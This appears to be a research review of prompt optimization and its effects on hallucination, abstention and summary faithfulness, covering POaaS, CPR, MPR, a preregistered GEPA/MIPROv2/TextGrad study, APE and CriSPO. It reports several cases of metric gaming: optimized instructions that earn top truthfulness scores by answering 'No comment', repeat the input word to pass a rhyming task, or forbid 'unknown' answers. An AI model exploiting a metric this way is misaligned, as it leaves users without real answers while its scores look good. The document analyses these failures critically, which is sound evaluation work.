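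A bad search can be harmless if the initial prompt stays among the candidates. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), an optimizer found nothing better in three runs and returned the original prompt. Shim and colleagues don't say whether their optimizers could do the same. A developer who compared the old and new prompts on a few hundred fresh questions would have noticed a 32-point loss and kept the old prompt.

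Prompt optimization can also make small models more accurate. In *Modular Prompt Optimization*, Sharma and Henley (2026) divided the prompt into five fixed sections, such as the task, the constraints and the output format, and had a critic model suggest improvements to each section separately. They also removed repetition so that the prompt didn't keep growing. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 57.2% to 61.5% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. With Mistral 7B, it rose by about two points on each. TextGrad, which rewrites the whole prompt at once, hardly changed the scores. Sharma and Henley measured only accuracy, but their result shows that the losses in Shim and colleagues' study depend on the optimizer and how it was run, and aren't inevitable for small models.

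### What the factuality scores measure

Two of the three datasets grouped under "factuality" mostly test faithfulness to text supplied in the prompt. HaluEval's question-answering prompts have a field for relevant knowledge, and most HalluLens prompts contain text from Wikipedia. Only the FActScore prompts, which ask for a biography of a named person, reliably test what the model claims from memory. The optimizers' losses on those prompts ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points, all well within sampling error. The study therefore offers almost no evidence that optimized prompts increase false claims from memory.

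In the original version of *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ask short questions without supplying any text and report refusals separately. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 83.1% of these questions, answered 8.7% correctly and answered 8.2% falsely, so 48.4% of the answers it gave were false.

Those numbers are relevant because they come from the same 8B model that Shim and colleagues used. The model refuses so often that an optimizer could turn many abstentions into guesses, and a separate refusal rate would show whether it did. Shim and colleagues use two labels, and count both correct answers and abstentions as "not hallucinated". A fall in factuality could therefore mean that abstentions became guesses or that correct answers became false ones.

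The HalluLens prompts also came with a short instruction not to invent facts that the text didn't support or, for questions about things that don't exist, to say "I don't know" rather than guess. All three optimizers lowered scores more on HalluLens than on the other two factuality datasets. One possible reason is that thousands of extra tokens weakened the effect of this instruction, but nobody has tested this.

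Shim and colleagues changed FActScore even more. In the original *FActScore* paper, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) divide a biography into short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculate the percentage that Wikipedia supports. The biographies they examined averaged 26 to 41 such facts, depending on the system that wrote them. They designed the measure because a yes-or-no verdict is inadequate for text that mixes true and false claims. Shim and colleagues went back to a yes-or-no verdict, under which a biography with one false date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

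This makes the score depend heavily on length. Suppose each fact independently has a 94% chance of being supported. A biography with 30 facts would be free of errors 16% of the time, and one with 15 facts 40% of the time. A prompt that merely led the model to write less would look like a large improvement. An optimizer could also halve the errors in most biographies with hardly any change in the score. Shim and colleagues don't report how long the biographies were.

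The judge can also make mistakes. Bang and colleagues checked theirs and found it about 96% accurate at judging correctness. Shim and colleagues give no such figure for GPT-5. Random errors would mostly blur the differences between methods, but a judge that tends to grade longer responses more harshly could create differences that aren't there.

### How POaaS repairs individual queries

Shim and colleagues' own method, POaaS (short for Prompt Optimization as a Service), doesn't search for a better instruction. It edits each query just before the model sees it, and it never scores candidate prompts on a development set. There are five steps:

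1. **Score the query.** Simple rules give it four scores between 0 and 1, for typos, completeness, fluency and clarity. For example, a query of fewer than five words loses 0.25 for completeness.
2. **Decide whether to skip it.** A query that seems good enough goes to the model unchanged, because an unnecessary edit could distort its meaning.
3. **Send it to specialists.** The Cleaner corrects spelling and grammar if the typo score is above 0.30. The Paraphraser rewrites the query if fluency is below 0.80. The Fact-Adder supplies up to three short facts if completeness is below 0.70.
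4. **Reject risky edits.** POaaS measures "drift", which is 1 minus a similarity score based on matching characters and words. On clean queries, the limit is 0.15 for the Cleaner and 0.08 for the Paraphraser. The final query can be at most 2.4 times as long as the original. Other checks look for lost names or numbers and for added facts that give away the answer.
5. **Combine what remains.** POaaS applies the Cleaner's edits, then the Paraphraser's, and puts any added facts in front. If every edit fails the checks, the original query goes through.

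On average, each query required about 0.95 seconds, 1.4 calls to specialists and 48 additional tokens. With the 3B model, average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0% and average factuality from 44.5% to 48.1%. With the 8B model, both rose by 1.4 points. By the same test as before, only the 3B model's factuality gain is larger than sampling error, and it depends mostly on FActScore, which rose from 16.6% to 22.0%.

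Even if POaaS improved both accuracy and factuality, that wouldn't show whether optimizing a prompt does the same. Its Fact-Adder adds information to the query, while rewording a general instruction does not. The Fact-Adder is also a Llama model further trained on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a related database. HalluLens takes its questions from Wikipedia, and FActScore uses Wikipedia to check biographies. Shim and colleagues kept the test items out of the training data, but the Fact-Adder still learned from the same source that two of the tests use. The three optimizers used only the ordinary model.

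There is a further problem, because the published rules don't seem to allow this gain. POaaS calculates the overall quality of a query as:

q = 1 − max( typo, 0.70 − completeness, 0.80 − fluency, 0.70 − clarity )

Negative shortfalls count as 0. POaaS skips the query if q is above 0.75 and the typo score is below 0.20. The listed deductions can't bring completeness below 0.55, fluency below 0.75 or clarity below 0.67, so the largest possible shortfall is 0.15, for completeness. Any query with a typo score below 0.20 therefore has a q of at least 0.80, and POaaS skips it however vague or incomplete it is.

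The biography prompt "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie." has no spelling mistakes, so by these rules it should reach the model unchanged and produce the same biography as before. Even if POaaS didn't skip the prompt, the length limit would let it add only about 40 characters to the original 29, hardly enough for one fact. Yet POaaS had its largest factuality gain on biography prompts like this one. The cause of the gain is uncertain. The software may have used different settings from the published ones, or mistakenly given many clean queries high typo scores.

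Shim and colleagues also removed the specialists one at a time to see what each contributed. The scores in the resulting table must be averages over the three accuracy tests, although the caption describes them as "averaged over all six benchmarks". The scores without optimization are 63.7% and 70.1%, which match the averages for those three tests, while averages over all six would be 54.1% and 61.0%. The table therefore shows which specialist helped accuracy, but not how any of them affected hallucination.

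The Fact-Adder improved accuracy on clean queries the most. With the 3B model, it raised the average by 1.9 points on its own, while the Cleaner alone raised it by 0.2. When Shim and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the words in each query, the Cleaner helped more, adding 5.8 points on its own compared with 0.4 for the Fact-Adder alone. The full system's largest gain came when they deleted 15% of the words, and the 3B model's accuracy fell to 40.2% without repair and 47.6% with it. These results make a good case for correcting damaged queries, but the published scores for those queries cover only accuracy.

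### Two earlier repair systems, CPR and MPR

Reducing hallucination by repairing queries is a slightly older idea. In October 2025, a team at Korea University published two systems that fix badly written queries and add explanatory descriptions. The team didn't measure task accuracy in either paper. They had a judge model rate hallucination and quality on scales from 0 to 1, and reported a win rate, the share of cases in which the judge preferred the response to the repaired query.

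In *CPR*, Shim, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested Curative Prompt Refinement on 8,000 poorly formed questions from a Google dataset. A small fine-tuned model cleans up each question and writes several descriptions of what it is about. CPR then keeps the descriptions with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. When Llama-2-7B repaired the questions and GPT-3.5 answered them, the hallucination rating fell from 0.16 to 0.04 and the win rate was 96%. Without the descriptions, the rating fell only to 0.10 and the win rate was 78%.

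Low perplexity is a questionable basis for choosing descriptions because a fluent falsehood can be just as predictable as a fact. The results table also lists win rates and hallucination ratings of 0 with GPT-3.5 for two of the models that did the repairs, apparently as placeholders for missing results.

Shim, Ju and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Multi-stage Prompt Refinement for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. Their system, MPR, corrects punctuation first, then spelling and grammar, then wrong or ambiguous terms. They deliberately damaged questions from four datasets, including GSM8K, and had GPT-3.5 judge the responses. On GSM8K, the average hallucination rating fell from 0.84 to 0.52, and MPR's average win rate was 78%. GSM8K problems have known numerical answers, so accuracy would have been easy to measure, but the paper doesn't report it.

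Its tables are also hard to reconcile. One, meant to show the effect of the damage, lists hallucination ratings of 0.27 to 0.47 for GSM8K responses, depending on how badly the question was damaged. Another lists ratings of 0.45 to 0.60 after repair. If the first table describes unrepaired questions, the repairs made hallucination worse. But the second table lists a rating of 0.84 without repair, which would mean the repairs clearly reduced hallucination.

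Even if the tables agreed, a win rate wouldn't show whether accuracy and hallucination moved in the same direction. A judge can prefer a response because it is clearer or more detailed, and both responses in a pair may contain false claims. Newer work on rewriting individual queries still relies on win rates. *Don't Generate, Classify! Low-Latency Prompt Optimization with Structured Complementary Prompt*, for instance, reports improvements in win rate of up to 26.5% on four question-answering benchmarks.

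## A preregistered test of requirements the optimizer was not scored on

Scoring only accuracy should in theory reward prompts that suppress abstention, but testing this requires an experiment in which accuracy rises. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) used GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad to raise accuracy on questions about supplied text. They then checked whether the model still followed the prompt's other instructions, including one to abstain when the text didn't contain the answer.

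Accuracy more than doubled with the optimized prompts, but abstention fell sharply on one of the two question-answering datasets, by the measure Han and Kim had chosen in advance. A limit on response length caused the drop. When they raised the limit, the model abstained about as often with the optimized prompts as with the initial one.

### Four requirements and one score

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the candidate prompts. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. They stored the plan in their own code repository instead of an outside registry, which gives readers somewhat weaker assurance.

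HotpotQA questions require information from two Wikipedia articles. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (2019) describes the "distractor" version that Han and Kim used, in which the model receives ten paragraphs, including the two it needs. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a length limit. Haiku 4.5 scored 90.8% on IFEval before optimization, which changed the score by less than a point, so the informative results come from the other two tasks.

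For those two, the initial prompt described the task and stated four requirements:

- Respond with a single JSON object (a structured format that other programs can read) and nothing else.
- Cite the titles of the paragraphs that support the answer, using only titles from the supplied text. This applied only to HotpotQA.
- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain enough information.
- Keep the answer to 20 words or fewer.

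Simple programs checked each requirement, so no judge model could introduce errors. The checks were fairly crude. For example, the citation check tested whether the cited titles appeared in the input, but not whether the paragraphs with those titles supported the answer.

The optimizers received only one score, exact match, and every question in their search was answerable (100 for training and 150 for validation on each task). "UNANSWERABLE" therefore always scored 0, and deleting the sentence that required it would not have lowered an optimizer's score. Unanswerable questions appeared only in the test sets, where they made up 200 of the 400 SQuAD 2.0 questions and 150 of the 450 HotpotQA questions. Han and Kim created the unanswerable HotpotQA questions by removing the supporting paragraphs.

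This is close to the situation in which a guess can only help. However, the optimizers could rewrite only the instructions, so MIPROv2 couldn't suppress abstention by adding worked examples, none of which would have included an abstention.

Han and Kim ran each optimizer three times per task and compared the responses to the old and new prompts question by question. If the model met a requirement under the initial prompt and broke it under the optimized one, they counted a new violation. The reverse was a repair. Their main measure was:

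net regression = (new violations − repairs) / all test questions

They also ran the initial prompt twice to see how much the responses varied by chance. New violations of any requirement appeared on at most 0.7% of questions.

### An apparent collapse in abstention

On HotpotQA, exact match rose from 19.3% to 53.6% with GEPA, 51.7% with TextGrad and 40.6% with MIPROv2, but recorded abstention on the unanswerable questions fell from 89.3% to between 22.2% and 58.0%. Citations also seemed to get worse, with a net regression of 10.7 to 41.6 points.

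At face value, this is a severe trade-off. The model gave many more correct answers but seemed to have largely stopped abstaining when it should.

Results differed on SQuAD 2.0, where exact match rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, and failures to abstain fell by between 2.0% and 5.7% of all test questions. Half of those questions were unanswerable, so abstention on the unanswerable ones rose by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points. The length limit cut off none of these responses, so this is the study's cleanest evidence on abstention, and it goes against the prediction.

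In Han and Kim's preregistered test, which combined the two tasks, all three optimizers met the criterion for harming at least one requirement, because of their effects on citations and answer length. Abstention fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, measured over all test questions, but the 95% interval included zero for every optimizer. Each interval comes from only six runs, which Han and Kim warn is too few for a reliable interval.

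They also noticed that violations of the citation, abstention and length requirements rose and fell together from one HotpotQA run to the next. Those are quite different behaviors, so a shared cause seemed likely.

### How the output cap produced the loss

The model could write at most 200 tokens per response on the question-answering tasks. With the initial prompt, 90% of HotpotQA responses used 85 tokens or fewer. With the optimized prompts, the model often restated the question and worked through the paragraphs before giving its JSON object. Many responses reached the cap before the object appeared.

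The grading program looked for the first JSON object in each response. If it found none, it scored the exact match as zero and recorded a violation of every content requirement that applied. One cut-off response to an unanswerable question could therefore count as a bad citation, an overlong answer and a failure to abstain, even though it contained no answer.

Han and Kim checked this explanation against stored responses. All 1,629 question-answering responses without a readable object were exactly 200 tokens long. On HotpotQA, such responses accounted for 98.4% of the new citation violations. On the questions where both prompts produced a readable object, the net regression in abstention was between 0.1 and 1.0 points, and citations improved slightly.

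That comparison may leave out the hardest questions, since the model probably reasons longest on those. Han and Kim therefore reran the initial prompt and the nine optimized HotpotQA prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens. All 4,500 responses finished normally. The table shows averages over each optimizer's three runs, with exact match measured on the answerable questions and abstention on the unanswerable ones.

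| HotpotQA measure | Output cap | Initial | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Recorded abstention | 200 | 89.3% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 58.0% |
| Recorded abstention | 1,024 | 89.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 87.8% |
| No readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable answer | 1,024 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

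With the larger cap, abstention was within two points of its initial level for all three optimizers. Accuracy rose further, and MIPROv2 went from the lowest exact match of the three to the highest.

The new run was necessary because a response cut off while the model was expressing doubt might still have ended in a guess. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that models often express uncertainty in their reasoning and then give a confident final answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't do this here.

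The cap affected unanswerable questions most. They made up a third of the HotpotQA test set, but Han and Kim's figures imply that they accounted for about two thirds of the cut-off responses with GEPA and about half with MIPROv2. Perhaps the model kept searching the paragraphs for evidence that wasn't there.

The optimizers could not detect this because the search included no unanswerable questions. A cut-off response could lower a prompt's score only if the question was answerable. Scoring only answerable questions therefore hid some damage, but the damage was missing answers rather than false ones. A count of "failed abstentions" includes both responses that stop halfway and confident inventions, which are different kinds of failure for a user.

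Other models are just as sensitive to the cap. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model at several caps on a single task. Raising the cap from 256 to 512 tokens reduced the share of responses cut off from 59.2% to 3.0% and increased accuracy from 51.6% to 92.0%. The paper recommends raising the cap and measuring again whenever a low score comes with many truncated responses.

One requirement, to write only JSON, suffered even with 1,024 tokens. The optimized prompts usually kept that instruction, but 25.7% to 62.2% of their responses put reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 2.7% for the initial prompt. The initial prompt hardly ever produced strictly valid output either, but its usual fault was a pair of code markers around the object, which software can easily strip. The added reasoning is a problem if the program receiving the response rejects it, but not if the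 program skips to the answer.

Accuracy scoring may favour this change because rigid formats can interfere with reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that forcing models to write JSON lowered their scores on a reasoning task, although it sometimes helped with classification. Han and Kim didn't test the effect of reasoning separately.

### What two filters cost in accuracy

Han and Kim also tried two simple methods, which they call gates, for protecting the unscored requirements. A gate counted as successful if it removed at least half of the new violations and lowered accuracy by no more than one point. Neither gate met both criteria for any optimizer on either question-answering task.

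After the search, the selection gate tested the three best candidates from each run on the validation questions and 50 unanswerable ones. It accepted only candidates with no net regression on any requirement. If none passed, the developer would keep the initial prompt.

On HotpotQA, the selection gate rejected all 21 optimized candidates, so exact match was 18.7% and the entire accuracy gain was lost. On SQuAD 2.0, the gate accepted an optimized prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match was 50% to 61%, compared with 72% to 78% without the gate.

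The gate used the 200-token cap, so on HotpotQA it probably rejected prompts mainly because their responses were cut off. A larger cap would have helped, but the rule was also too strict. One changed response among 150 to 200 could disqualify a prompt, and in three HotpotQA runs the initial prompt failed when the gate compared it with its own earlier results. Even with 1,024 tokens, GEPA's and TextGrad's prompts had an average net regression of half a point on abstention, which the rule doesn't allow.

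During the search, the in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any response that broke a requirement, and the optimizer received a description of the violation. With GEPA, the share of strictly valid JSON responses on HotpotQA rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, while exact match fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. With TextGrad, the share of valid responses rose from 63.6% to 78.4%, while exact match fell from 51.7% to 37.7%.

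At the larger cap of 1,024 tokens, the in-loop gate still lowered exact match, from 62.2% to 54.9% for GEPA and from 54.9% to 42.8% for TextGrad. Fewer responses included reasoning before the JSON object, which may explain part of the loss.

MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its gated runs on the two tasks, even though that prompt's gated score was only about 5% on HotpotQA and zero on SQuAD 2.0. The prompt scored so low because its code markers broke the format rule on more than 90% of questions. Han and Kim couldn't explain why MIPROv2 found nothing better.

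The in-loop gate also did not directly protect abstention, because the search used only answerable questions and a failure to abstain could never trigger the penalty. GEPA and TextGrad gave up accuracy for better formatting, but there is no evidence that this reduced false answers. A gate meant to limit hallucination would have to include unanswerable questions and distinguish a false answer from a missing one. Han and Kim present their gates only as simple reference points, and optimizers built for several objectives may do better.

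### Errors that exact match can't separate

The abstention results cover only half of the question. On answerable questions, a response that doesn't match the reference answer could be a false answer, a needless "UNANSWERABLE" or a correct answer in different words. Han and Kim don't report how many of each there were, so readers can't calculate the hallucination rate.

The initial scores suggest that wording was a large part of the problem. Haiku 4.5 was given the right paragraphs but matched the reference on only 19.3% of answerable HotpotQA questions. Agrawal and colleagues report an initial HotpotQA score of 42.3% for Qwen3 8B, a small open model that had to search for its paragraphs first. Han and Kim list a diagnosis of the low starting score among their additional analyses but don't give the result.

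The prompt allowed answers of up to 20 words, while HotpotQA's reference answers are usually a short name or date. Under exact match, "The country is Sweden" scores 0 if the reference is "Sweden". *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) describes this weakness.

Brevity alone can produce gains of this size on word-matching metrics. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with three answering prompts on a set of questions about long conversations. The model's average word overlap with the reference answers ranged from 18.7% to 52.9%, and the paper attributes the whole difference to how wordy the answers were.

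Optimization usually raises Haiku 4.5's scores by much less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six optimizers on four tasks with this model, and 49% of the 72 runs scored below the unoptimized prompt. Only one task improved under all six optimizers. It required a structured format that the model could produce but didn't use by default, and the largest gain was 6.8 points. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* also found no significant gain for Haiku 4.5. Gains of 36 to 45 points on HotpotQA therefore suggest that the initial prompt had a fault that was easy to fix.

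Better reasoning can't explain the whole gain. With the cap at 1,024 tokens, about 116 of the 450 responses to TextGrad's prompts included reasoning before the JSON object. Judging by the abstentions that the smaller cap had cut off, at least 40 or so of those responses must have been to unanswerable questions. That leaves at most about 75 answerable questions on which the model reasoned first, but TextGrad gained 107 exact matches. Roughly 30 or more of those matches must have come from something else, such as shorter answers or fewer needless abstentions.

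Of these explanations, only better reasoning would have replaced false answers with correct ones. Shorter answers would have left the number of falsehoods unchanged, and fewer needless abstentions could have added some.

Han and Kim's numbers set an upper limit on the hallucination rate. If every response that was neither an exact match nor a correct abstention contained a false answer, the rate on the whole HotpotQA test set would be 57% with the initial prompt and 27% to 34% with the optimized prompts and the larger cap. The limit fell by 23 to 30 points, but the actual rate may have started far below it, so hallucination could have risen or fallen. Anyone with the stored responses could settle this by having a person or a judge model identify which mismatches on answerable questions contain false answers.

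### Conditions that made abstention easier to keep

Across the two question-answering tasks, the optimized prompt still contained a requirement's key phrase in 61 of 63 cases. The scoring didn't reward keeping the abstention instruction, but deleting it would gain few points, because a model that follows it well will rarely abstain when the answer is in the supplied text. Searching for key phrases also can't detect a change elsewhere in the prompt that weakens or contradicts an instruction.

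The searches were also small. Each could call Haiku 4.5 at most 500 times and tried between one and ten distinct prompts. Agrawal and colleagues allowed GEPA to run a multi-step program 6,871 times on HotpotQA. A longer search would have had more chances to find a prompt that suppresses abstention, and more data to detect that prompt's small advantage.

Small losses could also have gone unnoticed. Han and Kim estimate that their design could reliably detect a net regression of about 15 points, under a modest assumption about how similar results within a run are. With only 150 unanswerable HotpotQA questions, a real drop of a few points in abstention would be hard to tell apart from the one- or two-point differences in the table.

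Han and Kim also chose the decisive analyses after seeing the results. This matters less than usual for the truncation finding, because raising the cap tested the explanation directly and eliminated the cut-off responses. It matters more for the claim that abstention didn't change, which they didn't test for statistical significance.

Removing the evidence is also a relatively easy test of abstention. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) asked three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions, some of them from HotpotQA, under different conditions. The models were told to abstain if the text was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the supporting paragraphs were missing, but 41.6% when one paragraph had been altered to support a false answer, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted falsehood. Asking the models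 to reason about the evidence before answering made little difference. Han and Kim didn't include misleading paragraphs, so an optimized prompt could have made the model more likely to repeat false claims from the text without affecting their results.

Their test also measures faithfulness to a supplied text, not the accuracy of claims from memory. A model may answer an "unanswerable" HotpotQA question correctly from memory. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the supplied text was insufficient. Noticing that a paragraph is missing is also a different task from noticing that one doesn't remember a birthday, so an optimizer could leave the first ability intact and still encourage guessing when no text is supplied.

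Finally, Haiku 4.5 is unusually willing to abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models difficult factual questions without supplying any text, and told them to answer only if confident. Haiku 4.5 answered 16% correctly and gave false answers to 26% of the rest, or about 22% of all questions. GPT-5, at high reasoning, answered 39% correctly but gave false answers to about 49% of all questions.

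In the benchmark's announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested. This rate is the share of false answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis now lists a rate of 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. A model that readily abstains may follow an abstention instruction whatever else an optimizer adds to the prompt, while one that tends to guess may ignore it with much less encouragement. Han and Kim planned to repeat the experiment with an open-weight model but didn't.

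## Experiments that optimized for truthfulness, alone or with task quality

An optimizer can search for truthfulness directly if the metric rewards it. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues tried this in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (November 2022), before OPRO, EvoPrompt or GEPA existed. When they scored only truthfulness, the search favoured instructions that led the model to reply "No comment". Later studies combined factuality with task quality, and one made summaries more faithful to their sources with almost no loss of quality. But most research on optimizing prompts for several goals leaves factuality out.

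### "No comment" as a truthful answer

Zhou and colleagues' optimizer, APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), gives a language model a few questions with their answers and prompts it to guess what instruction could have produced the answers. It collects many guesses, scores each on training questions and keeps the best. Rewriting the best instructions over several rounds helped only slightly, so the researchers usually ran a single round.

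For the truthfulness experiment, Zhou and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, in 38 categories such as health, law and politics. OpenAI's InstructGPT generated 200 instructions, APE scored them on 100 of the questions, and the researchers tested the ten best on the other 717. They selected instructions separately for the share of answers that were true, the share that were informative, and the share that were both. Two judge models from the benchmark's creators scored the answers. The creators had found that their automated metrics agreed with human graders more than 90% of the time.

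TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as true because it asserts nothing false, so its truthfulness score is 100% minus the hallucination rate. A model can therefore get a perfect score by never answering. Some of APE's instructions reached very high truthfulness by exploiting this, with answers that contained almost no information. One instruction let the model "decline to answer" and say it had no comment.

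APE found a similar loophole in a rhyming task. Four of its five best instructions told the model to repeat the input word, which scored almost perfectly because every word rhymes with itself. Optimizing for accuracy can instead discourage a model from answering "unknown". *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a logic task with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown", where an optimized prompt told the model never to answer "unknown" because that was the least common correct answer. "Unknown" was a possible correct answer in this task, not an abstention, but the metric rewarded the instruction in the same way.

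The best instructions for the combined goal produced answers that were both true and informative over 40% of the time, compared with 30% for a human-written prompt. Zhou and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since nobody had chosen the human prompt carefully. Their instructions also tended to produce answers that were either very truthful or very informative.

The combined score, like accuracy, is 0 for both a false answer and "No comment", which is true but not informative. The gain of more than ten points therefore doesn't by itself show that false answers became rarer.

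The same paper reports a gain in maths, but with a different prompt. Zhou and colleagues had InstructGPT solve problems using the prompt "Let's think step by step" and discarded the solutions with wrong answers. APE then searched for the opening phrase that made the remaining solutions most probable. The phrase it selected began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and mentioned being sure of the right answer. It raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. It improved performance on six of 12 reasoning tasks. The researchers didn't test this phrase on TruthfulQA, so the paper doesn't show that any single prompt improves both maths and truthfulness.

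### Tuning summaries for word overlap, then for faithfulness

Summarization is a better test of optimizing for both goals together, because a refusal scores badly on quality. *CriSPO* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first optimized prompts for ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written reference. In each round, a language model compares the outputs with the references, picks aspects to criticize, such as length or style, and suggests changes to the prompt. The optimizer then writes a new prompt based on the best earlier prompts and their scores and critiques.

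The researchers also measured AlignScore, an automated estimate of how well the source text supports a summary. The source texts were news articles (CNN), city council meetings (MeetingBank), chat conversations (SAMSum) and doctor–patient conversations (ACI-Bench). The table shows averages across four models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two of Anthropic's Claude models. The first number in each pair is for a hand-written prompt and the second for a prompt tuned only for ROUGE-1.

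| Dataset | ROUGE-1 | AlignScore | AlignScore of the human references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 36.3 → 40.6 | 82.3 → 82.2 | 78.7 |
| MeetingBank | 29.8 → 43.2 | 73.3 → 63.0 | 51.4 |
| SAMSum | 34.4 → 42.6 | 87.5 → 86.9 | 79.9 |
| ACI-Bench | 47.4 → 53.4 | 69.4 → 64.6 | 61.4 |

ROUGE-1 rose in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of eight points. AlignScore fell in 12, rose in two and didn't change in two, for an average loss of about four points. Six of the 12 losses are smaller than the standard deviation across three runs. The other six are on MeetingBank and ACI-Bench, where Llama 3's AlignScore fell by 8.5 and 10.2 points.

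The reference scores in the last column may explain these losses. Human-written references have lower AlignScores than the models' summaries, especially on MeetingBank, so a prompt that makes summaries more like the references will tend to lower AlignScore too. The largest losses came where the references scored furthest below the models. A lower score doesn't have to mean more invented facts. He and colleagues point out that AlignScore gives higher scores to verbatim copies and simple paraphrases than to summaries that condense the text more freely. But references can also contain facts that the source doesn't, and a model that imitates their style may then have to invent facts. People would have to check the summaries to tell these explanations apart.

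To improve faithfulness as well, He and colleagues added Automatic Suffix Tuning. They kept the ROUGE-tuned prompt fixed, appended the sentence "Every word of your summary must be faithful to the input/conversation", and let the optimizer rewrite only this suffix. The optimizer ranked candidates on ROUGE-1 and on AlignScore and scored each one by the average of its two ranks, which avoids putting the metrics on a common scale. But ranks ignore the size of a difference, so a tiny loss on one metric can cancel a large gain on the other.

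The next table gives the results for Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model. Each cell contains ROUGE-1 first and AlignScore second.

| Dataset | ROUGE-tuned prompt | With the untuned suffix | Whole prompt tuned | Only the suffix tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 40.7 / 66.5 | 40.6 / 69.5 | 40.6 / 69.6 | 40.4 / 78.1 |
| MeetingBank | 39.6 / 43.6 | 39.9 / 43.7 | 39.4 / 43.8 | 39.7 / 44.4 |
| SAMSum | 45.5 / 87.2 | 45.9 / 86.6 | 45.8 / 86.6 | 45.1 / 88.6 |
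| ACI-Bench | 54.4 / 66.7 | 55.2 / 69.0 | 54.5 / 66.5 | 54.3 / 70.0 |
| Average | 45.1 / 66.0 | 45.4 / 67.2 | 45.1 / 66.7 | 44.9 / 70.3 |

Tuning the suffix raised AlignScore by 4.3 points on average and lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.2. The largest ROUGE-1 loss was 0.4 points, on SAMSum. Tuning the whole prompt for both metrics raised AlignScore by only 0.7 points, less than adding the untuned sentence did. Perhaps a search that can change the whole prompt is more likely to lose wording that already works.

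Most of the average gain comes from CNN, where AlignScore rose by almost 12 points. The average gain on the other three datasets was about two points. On ACI-Bench, the untuned sentence already provided two thirds of the improvement and had the highest ROUGE-1 score of the four versions, so a developer might reasonably skip the search there.

The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can improve on one automated measure of faithfulness without losing much on a measure of quality. However, the baseline prompt had already been tuned for ROUGE-1, which may have made the summaries less faithful. A fair test of whether both faithfulness and quality improved would compare the final prompt with the original, untuned one. He and colleagues also used AlignScore to choose the suffix and to judge it, so a suffix that made the model copy more sentences could have scored well. Their human evaluation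 doesn't rule this out, because it measured how much of the reference content 20 SAMSum summaries included, not how many invented claims they contained.

### A study that reports higher accuracy and less hallucination

Ruksana, Kurra and Baradwaj (2026) report in the abstract of *Optimizing LLM Prompt Engineering with DSPy-Based Declarative Learning* that optimization in DSPy improved factual accuracy by 30–45% and reduced hallucination by about 25%. They describe tests with GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3-70B and Mistral-Large on six datasets, including HotpotQA, GSM8K and two sets of news summaries.

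Those figures don't answer the question of what happens when an optimizer scores only accuracy, because this objective includes a penalty for hallucination:

J(p) = α·A(p) − β·H(p)

Here A(p) is the accuracy of prompt p, H(p) is its hallucination rate, and α and β are their weights. The final version of the objective also excludes any prompt whose hallucination rate exceeds a limit ε. The paper gives no values for α, β or ε.

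Besides rewording the prompt, the system also retrieves documents, checks generated statements against them and runs detectors for unsupported claims. Any of these could reduce hallucination even with the original prompt. Ruksana and colleagues don't report a test of the initial prompt with the same retrieval and checks, so the contribution of the optimized wording is unknown.

The numbers are hard to assess. Accuracy rose by about 32% on HotpotQA and 45% on GSM8K, while hallucination fell by 25–30% with GPT-4-Turbo and 18–22% with LLaMA-3-70B, but the paper doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. It gives no hallucination figure for Mistral-Large. It also gives no sample sizes, variation between runs or scores before optimization for any of the six datasets.

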